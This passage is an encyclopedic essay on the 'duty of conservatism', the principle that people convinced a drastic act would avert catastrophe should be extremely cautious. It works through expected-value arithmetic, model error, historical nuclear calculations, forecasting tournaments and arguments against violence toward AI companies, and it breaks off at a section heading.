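# The duty of conservatism: caution for people who believe drastic action would avert a catastrophe

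## What the principle asks, and of whom

The duty of conservatism is an ethical principle that requires extreme caution from people who believe a terrible act would prevent something worse, because such beliefs are more likely to be mistaken than they seem to the people who hold them. The best-known expression of the reasoning it guards against comes from the Vietnam War. In February 1968, Peter Arnett of the Associated Press reported from Ben Tre, a provincial capital in the Mekong Delta, that an American major had told him, "It became necessary to destroy the town to save it." Viet Cong fighters had overrun most of the city, and allied commanders had decided to bomb and shell it regardless of civilian casualties. According to the text of the dispatch reproduced on the website This Day in Quotes, American advisers thought the firepower had probably contributed largely to the deaths of at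 least 500 civilians and possibly 1,000.

It is doubtful that anyone spoke the sentence. Arnett never named the major. Ralph Keyes, in a passage from *The Quote Verifier* (2006) quoted by the online archive Aphelis, points out that the fighting damaged Ben Tre heavily but did not level it, and that only a handful of American soldiers took part. Their senior officer, Phil Cannella, thought he might have said at most that it was a shame the town was destroyed, and believed that Arnett may have embellished this. Another veteran, Michael Miller, claimed in 2006 to have heard a "Major Booris" say nearly what Arnett printed, but others dispute that. A writer named Charen, quoted on a linguists' mailing list under the heading *war words glossed*, held that the Viet Cong had destroyed the town. James Reston had already expressed a similar thought in the New York Times. The day before the remark appeared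 there, he asked how America would save Vietnam "if we destroy it in a battle".

The military's official defence was less absurd than the famous sentence. It held that clearing the city street by street would have killed many Americans and even more civilians, which may have been true. The reasoning nearly always takes this form, in which people under pressure judge that a certain, immediate harm is worth causing because it will supposedly avert a larger one.

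A drastic act is one that causes or risks serious harm to people who have not agreed to it, and that is hard or impossible to undo. The duty of conservatism applies to anyone who could commit one, whether a military commander, a minister, a scientist or a private person acting alone. It matters as much to the friend or colleague they confide in, who may be the only person able to object in time.

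### Four strengths of the duty

The idea goes by several names. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, calls it a principle of caution, which entails "often not doing what one thinks is for the best" when doing it would be disruptive. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) has a rule of "conservatism with respect to uncertainty", which is to prefer courses of action that people have already used and approved, or that are very probably permissible, and otherwise to choose a clearly permissible alternative or ask someone. Both works are about how to design AI systems, but little of the reasoning is specific to machines. Schwitzgebel's model of humility is a professor who could easily out-argue an undergraduate about Kant but still allows that the undergraduate may be right.

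People disagree about how much the duty requires, and it comes in four strengths. The weakest requires believers only to trust their estimates less. Someone who feels 90 per cent sure that an act would help should reason as if the figure were a good deal lower, then decide in the ordinary way.

A stricter version leaves the estimate unchanged but requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm by more than a bare margin before anyone acts. One reason comes from a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which argues that you should never bet everything you have, even on a great bet. The post was about developing technology that could destroy the world, but the rule applies equally to anyone who would risk the world to stop that technology. The rule is not absolute, since the post also accepts that every technology carries some tiny risk of disaster and that nobody should refuse vaccination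 for that reason.

The requirement to hand the decision to others is stricter still. Schwitzgebel objects that standard consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results, makes everyone "a decider for the world". If one person's action is enough to bring about an outcome, one person in 100 can do it even when the other 99 think it a mistake. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. Schwitzgebel proposes seeking the approval of others first, taking a small step, and waiting to see how they react. It matters who the others are, because a believer who consults only people with the same unusual values has handed over little of the decision. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant approach to the study of human extinction rests on values that most people do not share.

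In its strongest form, the duty is never to take the drastic action. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, states the rule as a deliberate paradox: the tribe's own welfare requires that nobody commit murder, "even for the good of the tribe". He avoids forbidding murder only when it *seems* to benefit the tribe, because people would reply that in their case it really does. The rule he states is an ethical injunction, a prohibition that holds even against one's own conclusion that the act is right. Yudkowsky defends it by its consequences, arguing that human brains are untrustworthy judges of acts that also benefit the person who commits them.

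### Neighbouring ideas

Pacifists reject war, and some reject all violence, as wrong in itself. They would object to a drastic act even if the calculation behind it were perfect, whereas the duty of conservatism, in all but its strongest form, allows force that survives scrutiny. The duty also applies to nonviolent acts, such as a vast fraud in a good cause. A person can hold it without being a pacifist. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) condemns individual violence against AI companies but calls for an international ban on building superhuman AI, enforced by military force as a last resort. He distinguishes the two by whether people can learn the rules and so avoid the force.

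The precautionary principle is easy to confuse with the duty of conservatism. It permits a regulator to restrict a dangerous activity before anyone has proved the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, cites Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of the principle often rely on, as accepting that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" where the risk is catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it. The duty of conservatism concerns the remedy rather than the danger, so the two can conflict. A person terrified of a catastrophe may appeal to precaution to justify a drastic act that is itself dangerous and against which nobody has taken precautions.

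Political conservatism shares a premise with the duty. Edmund Burke, whom Schwitzgebel names as a precedent, held that sudden and radical change has wide consequences that nobody can foresee, and that institutions that have lasted deserve some credit for it. *Why EA needs to be more conservative*, an essay addressed to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), recommends conservative habits of mind as a remedy for two problems with large-scale moral calculation: paralysis over unknowable consequences, and trains of argument that end in absurd beliefs. But the duty does not protect any particular order of society. The entry on conservatism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Sherlock, who in 1704 called maintaining the established form of government "the First and Highest Duty". Unlike Sherlock's duty, the duty of conservatism forbids a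 government to shell its own cities to maintain itself, and allows a revolutionary to seek change through pamphlets and elections.

### The believer's arithmetic

The case for a drastic act usually depends on probabilities. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Broome (2013) illustrates this in *A Small Chance of Disaster* with a fire extinguisher. Your house will probably never burn down, but a fire would be so bad that, even after multiplying by its small probability, the harm may outweigh the price of the extinguisher. An unlikely outcome can therefore be the most important consideration in a decision.

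The believer in a drastic act reasons in the same way. Let C be the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let D be the net effect of the act, meaning the amount by which it lowers the probability of the catastrophe once one has counted the ways in which it could raise it. Let H be the harm that the act itself does. The value of the act is then

V = C × D − H

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, so that C is about 8 billion lives, and the act would lower its probability by one in a thousand, say from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. D is 0.001, and the expected gain, C × D, is 8 million lives. Hardly any act a person could contemplate does that much harm, so V is positive for almost any H. More alarmingly, the act is worth doing whenever D is greater than H divided by C, so an act that kills a thousand people need only lower the probability by more than one in eight million.

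Disputing the size of C is unlikely to defeat the believer's argument. Broome does insist, against the economist Martin Weitzman, that the badness of any catastrophe is finite, since we are a finite species on a finite planet. This matters because an infinite C would justify any action with the slightest chance of helping. He also shows that a small chance of disaster does not automatically dominate a decision. A one-in-a-hundred chance of billions of deaths from climate change comes to tens of millions of expected deaths, about as many as likely climate change will cause anyway. But the believer's calculation seldom has anything that large to weigh against the chance of catastrophe. C may also be much greater than 8 billion. Extinction would prevent the existence of tens of trillions of future people, on what Broome calls a very conservative estimate. If those lives count as losses (he notes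 that most people intuitively think they do not), then even 10 trillion of them at D = 0.001 give an expected gain of 10 billion, more than the number of people now living.

Milder versions of the duty also make little difference to the calculation. A believer who halves D out of distrust for the estimate still expects to save 4 million lives. One who demands that the benefit be a hundred times the harm will still approve an act that kills a thousand people, since the required benefit is only 100,000 lives. As long as D is positive and not absurdly small, C is large enough to outweigh any modest adjustment.

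The verdict therefore depends on the size and sign of D. If the act would raise the probability of the catastrophe by one in a thousand, D is −0.001, and the expected loss is 8 million lives plus H. If the believer instead gives a credence of 0.51 to the act lowering the probability by one in a thousand and 0.49 to it raising the probability by the same amount, the average D is 0.00002 and the expected gain is 160,000 lives, before counting H. Swapping the two credences turns that gain into an expected loss of the same size. The verdict can thus depend on the difference between 0.51 and 0.49, which would be hard to defend on a question of this kind. The believer's credence in the catastrophe does not appear in the formula, but it limits how large D can be, because no act can lower a probability below zero.

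### The charge that there is no limit

After an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026, Dossier's newsletter article *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* accused those who warn that AI may end humanity of having built "an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action". The article is partisan and hostile, but it grants that leading figures in the movement condemned the violence and seemed sincere. It also raises a fair question about what they should do if the danger really is extinction, persuasion fails and democracy proves too slow.

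Such a premise can lead people to support extreme measures. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He was proposing a policy for states, not private persons, but an airstrike is drastic whoever orders it, and the duty applies to the officials who would have to decide. The formula does set a limit, since it rules out any act whose harm exceeds C × D, but in the example above that limit is 8 million deaths, which is too high to be reassuring.

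Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that the critics had confused the size of the danger with the usefulness of the act. However certain you are that your child has cancer, he wrote, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". He argued that if one company or researcher stopped work, others would carry on, so an attack would not avert the catastrophe and would discredit the people trying to avert it. In the formula, C can be as large as you like while D is zero or negative. He also rejected the argument that the danger must be unreal because believing in it might lead someone to violence. He is plainly right about this, since a true claim can be dangerous to believe.

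This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge because it depends on particular facts about the AI industry. Someone who faces a different catastrophe, or reads those facts differently, might calculate a positive D in good faith. The formula then provides no further restraint. Any restraint has to come from reasons to doubt the calculation, or from reasons not to act on it even when it seems sound.

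Those reasons lead to six checks, listed roughly in the order the believer would need them. Is the forecast of catastrophe sound? Would the act really make the catastrophe less likely? Why has nobody else who could have done it gone ahead? What might the believer, or the believer's circle, gain from it? Does the act break a rule that ought to hold regardless? What could the believer do instead that is lawful or reversible?

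## Testing the forecast of catastrophe

A person who contemplates a drastic act usually fears catastrophe because of an argument, such as a calculation, a scientific model or a chain of reasoning about where events are heading. They adopt the probability it gives as their own. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that this is a mistake because an argument can only give the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument is sound. Anyone who means to act on the figure has to allow for the chance that the argument is unsound.

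### When the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. The probability that matters for a decision is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The second product comes from model error, the possibility that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong.

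Suppose a believer has an argument that a catastrophe is 95 per cent likely. They think the argument is 60 per cent likely to be sound, and without it they would put the danger at about 5 per cent. Weighting the two estimates by the chances that the argument is sound and unsound gives (0.95 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.59, so the believer's credence in the catastrophe should be 59 per cent.

An argument that has convinced an intelligent person may still deserve only 60 per cent confidence, because it can fail at several points. Ord and colleagues distinguish an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that fixes the positions and masses of some bodies and ignores others, and a lot of arithmetic. All three have to be right, so someone who is 85 per cent confident of each should be only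 about 61 per cent confident of the whole. Forecasts about technologies or societies seldom rest on a theory as dependable as that of gravity.

Like the milder versions of the duty, this correction does little to restrain the believer when 8 billion lives are at stake. If an act would remove a hundredth of the danger, the correction reduces the expected number of lives saved only from 76 million to about 47 million. To lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 95 per cent to 10, the believer would have to give their own argument a one-in-eighteen chance of being sound, and the act would still save an expected 8 million lives.

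Allowing for model error can also raise the estimated probability of a disaster. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so they allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and only a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

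The formula thus pulls extreme estimates, high or low, towards whatever one would believe without the argument. A person convinced of doom should become less sure, but so should a person who trusts an expert's assurance that there is nothing to fear, which means the formula gives no general reason for calm. An estimate in the middle barely moves if the argument behind it is very probably sound. Ord and colleagues give the example of a shift from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

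If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Retractions in medical journals suggest a rate between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, if every journal faced the scrutiny that the best ones do. Even that range leaves out some flawed papers, because journals retract only those whose errors are both serious and conspicuous. Simple arithmetic goes wrong as well. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though such a mistake can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Physicists may make fewer errors than doctors, as Ord and colleagues concede, but their error rate is hardly a million times lower.

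Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis, central to the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, put the chance of producing a dangerous form of "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be here to notice if it had not. The collider had run for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected figure was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held despite the flaw.

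*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. A number that small is mostly an estimate of how improbable the event is if everyone has understood the physics. Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings was more persuasive because it gave three arguments in sequence. Any black holes would decay at once. If they did not, they would keep their electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would have done their damage long ago. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The conclusion fails only if all three arguments fail. A believer can apply the same test by asking whether the forecast is supported by a second argument that does not share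 the first one's premises, rather than by many essays that repeat one argument.

A believer needs some positive reason to think the catastrophe likely, because the impossibility of disproving it counts equally for and against every act. Some believers may appeal to model error, arguing that if no argument can completely rule out a disaster, and the disaster is bad enough, then perhaps anything is worth doing to prevent it. Ord and colleagues answer a version of this argument with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping the pencil will end the world, or that keeping hold of it will, and without a plausible mechanism the two possibilities cancel out.

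### Two calculations about bombs

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, physicists asked whether the heat might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they were convinced before the test that it could not, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he offered to take bets on the destruction of the world. Yet James Conant, who watched the test, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly believed the atmosphere had caught fire.

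The best-known version of the calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks the earlier reasoning was probably similar, but he has not seen the unpublished 1943 report that might confirm it. In the 1946 report, since released by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared how fast a burning region of air produces energy with how fast it radiates energy away. The region can ignite its surroundings only if it produces energy faster than it radiates it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming that the nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed and release as much energy as possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the physicists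 acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations, which made further work "highly desirable".

They were right that the air would not burn, although the outcome alone proves little, since the air would almost certainly not have burned even if the risk had been one in a thousand. Better evidence came in 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such an explosion. Setting off the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain. Wellerstein thinks that a false alarm prompted this study. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley had warned of an "ultimate catastrophe" and asked for someone to repeat the old calculation on a modern computer. Other scientists ridiculed him, but his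 request was reasonable and easy to grant.

The second calculation was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, though other sources put the prediction as low as 4 or as high as 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. The designers had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would react, as the Nuclear Secrecy Blog explains. That isotope, lithium-6, made up 40 per cent of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, so they had treated the rest as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

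Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of model failure in a hard science, among experts who knew how much was at stake. The example is fair, but the official history, Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), complicates it. Kunkle and Ristvet deny that 15 megatons was a complete surprise. The laboratory had also calculated a maximum yield for safety purposes, and 15 megatons was within it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. The historians also argue that the islands would have received fallout even if the bomb had performed as designed, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on the yield. Officers at the midnight briefing before the test wrongly expected no fallout to reach the nearest inhabited atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.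 Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they had some interest in defending their predecessors' physics. But if they are right, the islanders were harmed by a mistake in the fallout forecast, rather than by the error in the yield forecast that is usually remembered.

Bravo shows that experts can underestimate a danger, which is a reason not to dismiss a frightening forecast. The two calculations also suggest how a believer might test one. The physicists who studied the atmosphere exaggerated every danger, which strengthened their conclusion that nothing would happen. A person who predicts catastrophe has to do the reverse and, on every doubtful point, assume whatever makes catastrophe less likely. If catastrophe still comes out likely, the forecast has passed a severe test. Someone who chooses pessimistic assumptions because they feel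 prudent can end up mistaking a worst case for a prediction.

### How well anyone forecasts catastrophes

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. Nobody can measure calibration directly for forecasts of the end of civilisation. The largest attempt to find a substitute was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the year 2100, in four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded accuracy and paid participants for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

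The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in its forecasting tournament gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups differed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. People who feared one danger also tended to fear the others, which suggests that a general disposition to expect disaster accounts for some of the disagreement. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90 per cent of the tournament's forecasts of extinction through AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

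Months of argument in the tournament hardly changed the participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) remark in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of their views, and did so more freely on questions that nobody would score for decades. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

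There are reasons to doubt both sets of numbers. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a community that takes a particular interest in extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the announcement, about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The most disturbing evidence comes from a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of the risk of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when the researchers asked for odds, such as one in so many, rather than percentages. The effect is presumably weaker among people who work with probabilities every day, but nobody has shown by how much.

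By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the scores. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they could not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given them 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it that July. Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

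Accuracy on these questions had no detectable connection with views about long-term risk, so the scores support neither people who predict a catastrophe nor people who dismiss one. The scored questions also covered short-term events, whereas the extreme views were about the distant future, where forecasters get no feedback.

More recent estimates depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of May and June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI advanced slowly and 10 per cent if it advanced rapidly by 2030. In the rapid case, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was put at 15 per cent. The chance of AI causing one by 2030 was put at 0.08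 per cent in the slow case and 1 per cent in the rapid one.

These are opinions, but a believer can use them to estimate P(X|not A), the probability one would give the catastrophe without one's own argument. The views of informed people who do not rely on that argument are a sensible place to start. In the example above, replacing the believer's 5 per cent with the tournament experts' 6 per cent for extinction gives a total of 59.4 per cent, and using the superforecasters' 1 per cent gives 57.4 per cent. The choice of group changes the total by only two percentage points, so the result depends much more on how likely the believer's own argument is to be sound. Someone who puts the probability of an imminent catastrophe at 95 per cent is far above even the worried experts. This gap does not prove them wrong, but they should be able to say what those experts have missed.

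### Failed prophecies and ignored warnings

People who doubt a forecast of catastrophe often point to earlier ones that failed. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The famines of that decade were terrible, but they killed a small fraction of that number. A warning can look false because people heeded it and prevented the disaster, but Ehrlich can't use that defence because he had said it was too late for any emergency programme to avert the famines. He also favoured cutting off food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving. If governments had taken this advice, they would have starved people because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

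The other standard example is a small group around Dorothy Martin, who announced in 1954 that a flood would destroy much of the world and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers into the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no flood came, the believers became more convinced and began to seek converts. The book popularized the idea that a prophecy's failure only strengthens belief in it.

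*When Prophecy Fails* now looks unreliable. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concludes from archival evidence that Martin recanted, her group dissolved and its efforts to recruit ceased. According to the history website Bunk, Festinger's papers, which the University of Michigan unsealed in early 2025, contain evidence that the researchers and their hired observers manipulated the group. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. In a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, Kelly writes that later researchers who studied other failed prophecies generally did not find the same pattern. A forum post also entitled *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* observes that, on Kelly's account, Festinger and his colleagues' own dramatic prediction failed. SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger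 commit some sort of research fraud?*, quotes a report by the news site The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the whole study. But the book is no longer proof that people who predict catastrophe cannot learn from being wrong, since some of them evidently give up.

A record of failed predictions is strong evidence against someone who says that disaster is certain by a given date, but hardly any evidence against someone who says that it is possible. If people who announce a catastrophe with near certainty were right even half the time, the chance of ten independent predictions failing in a row would be about one in a thousand, so such a run would be strong evidence that such people are overconfident. If each warning instead had a 1 per cent chance of coming true, ten failures in a row would have a probability of about 90 per cent and would be almost no evidence against the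 warnings. The record is even less informative about predictions of extinction, because no one would be left to record one that came true.

The most useful record of past predictions is that of the believer's own argument. Martin's flood prediction has no bearing on a physicist's calculation, and Ehrlich's mistake is only slightly relevant, as a reminder that expertise in biology did not make him a good judge of agriculture and politics. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether the reasoning behind an estimate also predicts smaller, more common disasters, since those can be counted. A theory that predicts a great collapse next decade should usually predict some smaller failures this year. If these do not occur, that is evidence against the theory. If it predicts nothing before the catastrophe, the believer has no way to find out that it is wrong.

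People have also ignored warnings they should have heeded. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that the space shuttle *Challenger* was unsafe to launch in cold weather. Their managers and NASA overrode them, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously. The engineers had no large statistical trials, only judgement and a few worrying results, and decisions about risk often have to rest on such evidence. The obvious objection is that a low bar for evidence would let anyone demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this is no reason to ignore warnings whose claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

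The reply is right that dissenting experts deserve a hearing. *Challenger* shows that experts in a minority can be correct and that institutions can dismiss them for bad reasons, so being ignored doesn't prove a believer wrong. But the engineers wanted NASA to wait for a warmer day, and if they had been mistaken, the only harm would have been a short delay. Withholding food from a hungry country requires stronger evidence than a delay like that.

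## Testing whether the act would reduce the danger

An accurate forecast of catastrophe does not by itself justify any particular act. Even if the famines Ehrlich predicted had come, cutting off food aid might have starved people without saving anyone else. The claim that the danger is real and the claim that the act would reduce it need separate evidence, though believers often treat their confidence in the first as support for the second. The second claim concerns D, the act's net effect on the probability of the catastrophe.

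### The chance of helping and the chance of backfire

D is easier to judge in parts. An act may help, backfire or make no difference. Let p be the chance that it helps, and a the amount by which it would then lower the probability of the catastrophe. Let q be the chance that it backfires, and b the amount by which it would then raise that probability. Then

D = (p × a) − (q × b)

Suppose an act has a 2 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, a 3 per cent chance of raising it by 10 points, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. D is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1 of a percentage point. With 8 billion lives at stake, the act causes an expected 8 million deaths, on top of the harm it does directly. If the two chances are swapped, the same act saves an expected 8 million lives.

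Nobody can estimate such chances to within one percentage point. Even the participants in the forecasting tournament could not individually beat simple rules on questions that were resolved within three years. A believer has to predict how governments, rivals and the public would respond to something that may never have happened before, and will never find out what would have happened otherwise.

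The sizes are just as uncertain. If a backfire would do twice as much damage as a success would do good, the act has to be more than twice as likely to succeed as to backfire. People planning something usually imagine its success in detail, so they have some idea of p and a. Many have never thought about q and b, which amounts to setting them at zero, and then D cannot be negative. Writing down all four numbers, even roughly, at least exposes this mistake.

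### Cluelessness and its limits

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean the inability to tell whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act can affect who meets whom and which children are born, so its unforeseeable consequences vastly outnumber the foreseeable ones. Lenman presents this as an objection to judging acts by their results.

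Hilary Greaves answers part of the objection in *Cluelessness* (2016). If there is no more reason to expect an act's unforeseeable effects to be bad than good, they cancel out, and one can decide based on the foreseeable ones. For all the bandit knew, killing the woman was as likely to lead to a Hitler as sparing her. Greaves is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. One of her examples is health aid to poor countries, which saves lives but may also make citizens less active in politics. Drastic acts usually present the same problem. Such an act might frighten people into taking the danger seriously or discredit everyone who had warned of it, and a sensible person could argue for either.

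Under complex cluelessness, D has a range of possible values and there is no reason to pick the midpoint, so we can't set D to zero and conclude that the act is wrong because only the harm H remains. If the range runs from −0.1 to +0.1 of a percentage point, the act might cause an expected 8 million deaths or prevent as many, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to act. Cluelessness isn't a reason to do nothing either, since nobody can foresee all the effects of doing nothing.

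The better argument for restraint is that H is usually the only part of the calculation that anyone can predict with confidence. People who kill others for a benefit they cannot say is more likely than its opposite have no justification to offer their victims. A strict consequentialist may not be persuaded by this, because H is small compared with either end of the range, but still cannot say that the act is required.

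Some acts have predictable effects. A doctor who vaccinates a child against measles knows roughly what the vaccine will do, because doctors have vaccinated millions of children and the result does not depend on how governments or rivals respond. A few drastic acts are almost as predictable. In April 1927, when the Mississippi was in flood, the authorities in Louisiana broke open a levee below New Orleans to protect the city. As planned, the water flooded two less populous parishes, and it drove about 10,000 people from their homes. But levees upstream also gave way, one of them the next day, and those breaks would have spared the city anyway. D was therefore close to zero, because D compares the act with what would have happened without it.

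### Whether stopping one person would stop the danger

Yudkowsky thinks an attack on the AI industry would not avert the catastrophe, which amounts to putting p at about zero. He first argues, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that the industry could easily replace anyone it lost. If the head of Google DeepMind decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the laboratory down, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders ended all its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy the chips that company would have bought. No researcher holds a decisive secret either, because someone else would make a comparable discovery a few months later.

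He then argues that partial success is worth very little. Blocking one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but a superhuman AI built in Iceland could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to hold in every country. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of the victims. Yudkowsky concludes that only law backed by states could work, and that desperation does not make other methods effective. His precedent is nuclear proliferation. People who feared in 1945 that every country would acquire the bomb built an international regime to limit its spread instead of attacking the owners of uranium-mining companies, which would have been useless. The United States and the Soviet Union both cooperated with much of that regime.

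Yudkowsky also cites circumstantial evidence. A few supporters of faster AI development had taunted people who fear extinction for not resorting to violence, and he infers that these supporters expected violence to help the pro-development side. They could be wrong, or could simply have enjoyed the taunt, but a believer should still hesitate before doing what their opponents seem to want.

The weakest part of his argument is the low value he puts on delay. One reader objected that a few extra months could allow time for legislation or for research on making AI safe, and that local restrictions can add up. Another doubted that leading researchers are easy to replace, since rich competitors have spent heavily to catch up and failed. Both points are reasonable and suggest that p is somewhat above zero, but they do not affect q. A third reader pointed out that some local efforts help build the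 coalition a worldwide ban would need, whereas political violence makes it harder to build. An attack might therefore lose more time than it gained.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about AI, his argument would not cover a danger with a single cause. Suppose a dam is about to burst above a city, and its owner refuses to open the gates because the water would flood some farms. Opening them would remove the danger, and no competitor would build another dam the following month. Here p could be close to 1 and q close to 0, so any reason for restraint would have to come from the other checks. Believers should be slow to assume their case is like this, because most large dangers have several causes. They can test the assumption by asking what would happen in the year after the act succeeded, and who would have a reason to restart the dangerous activity.

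### The claim that there is nothing left to lose

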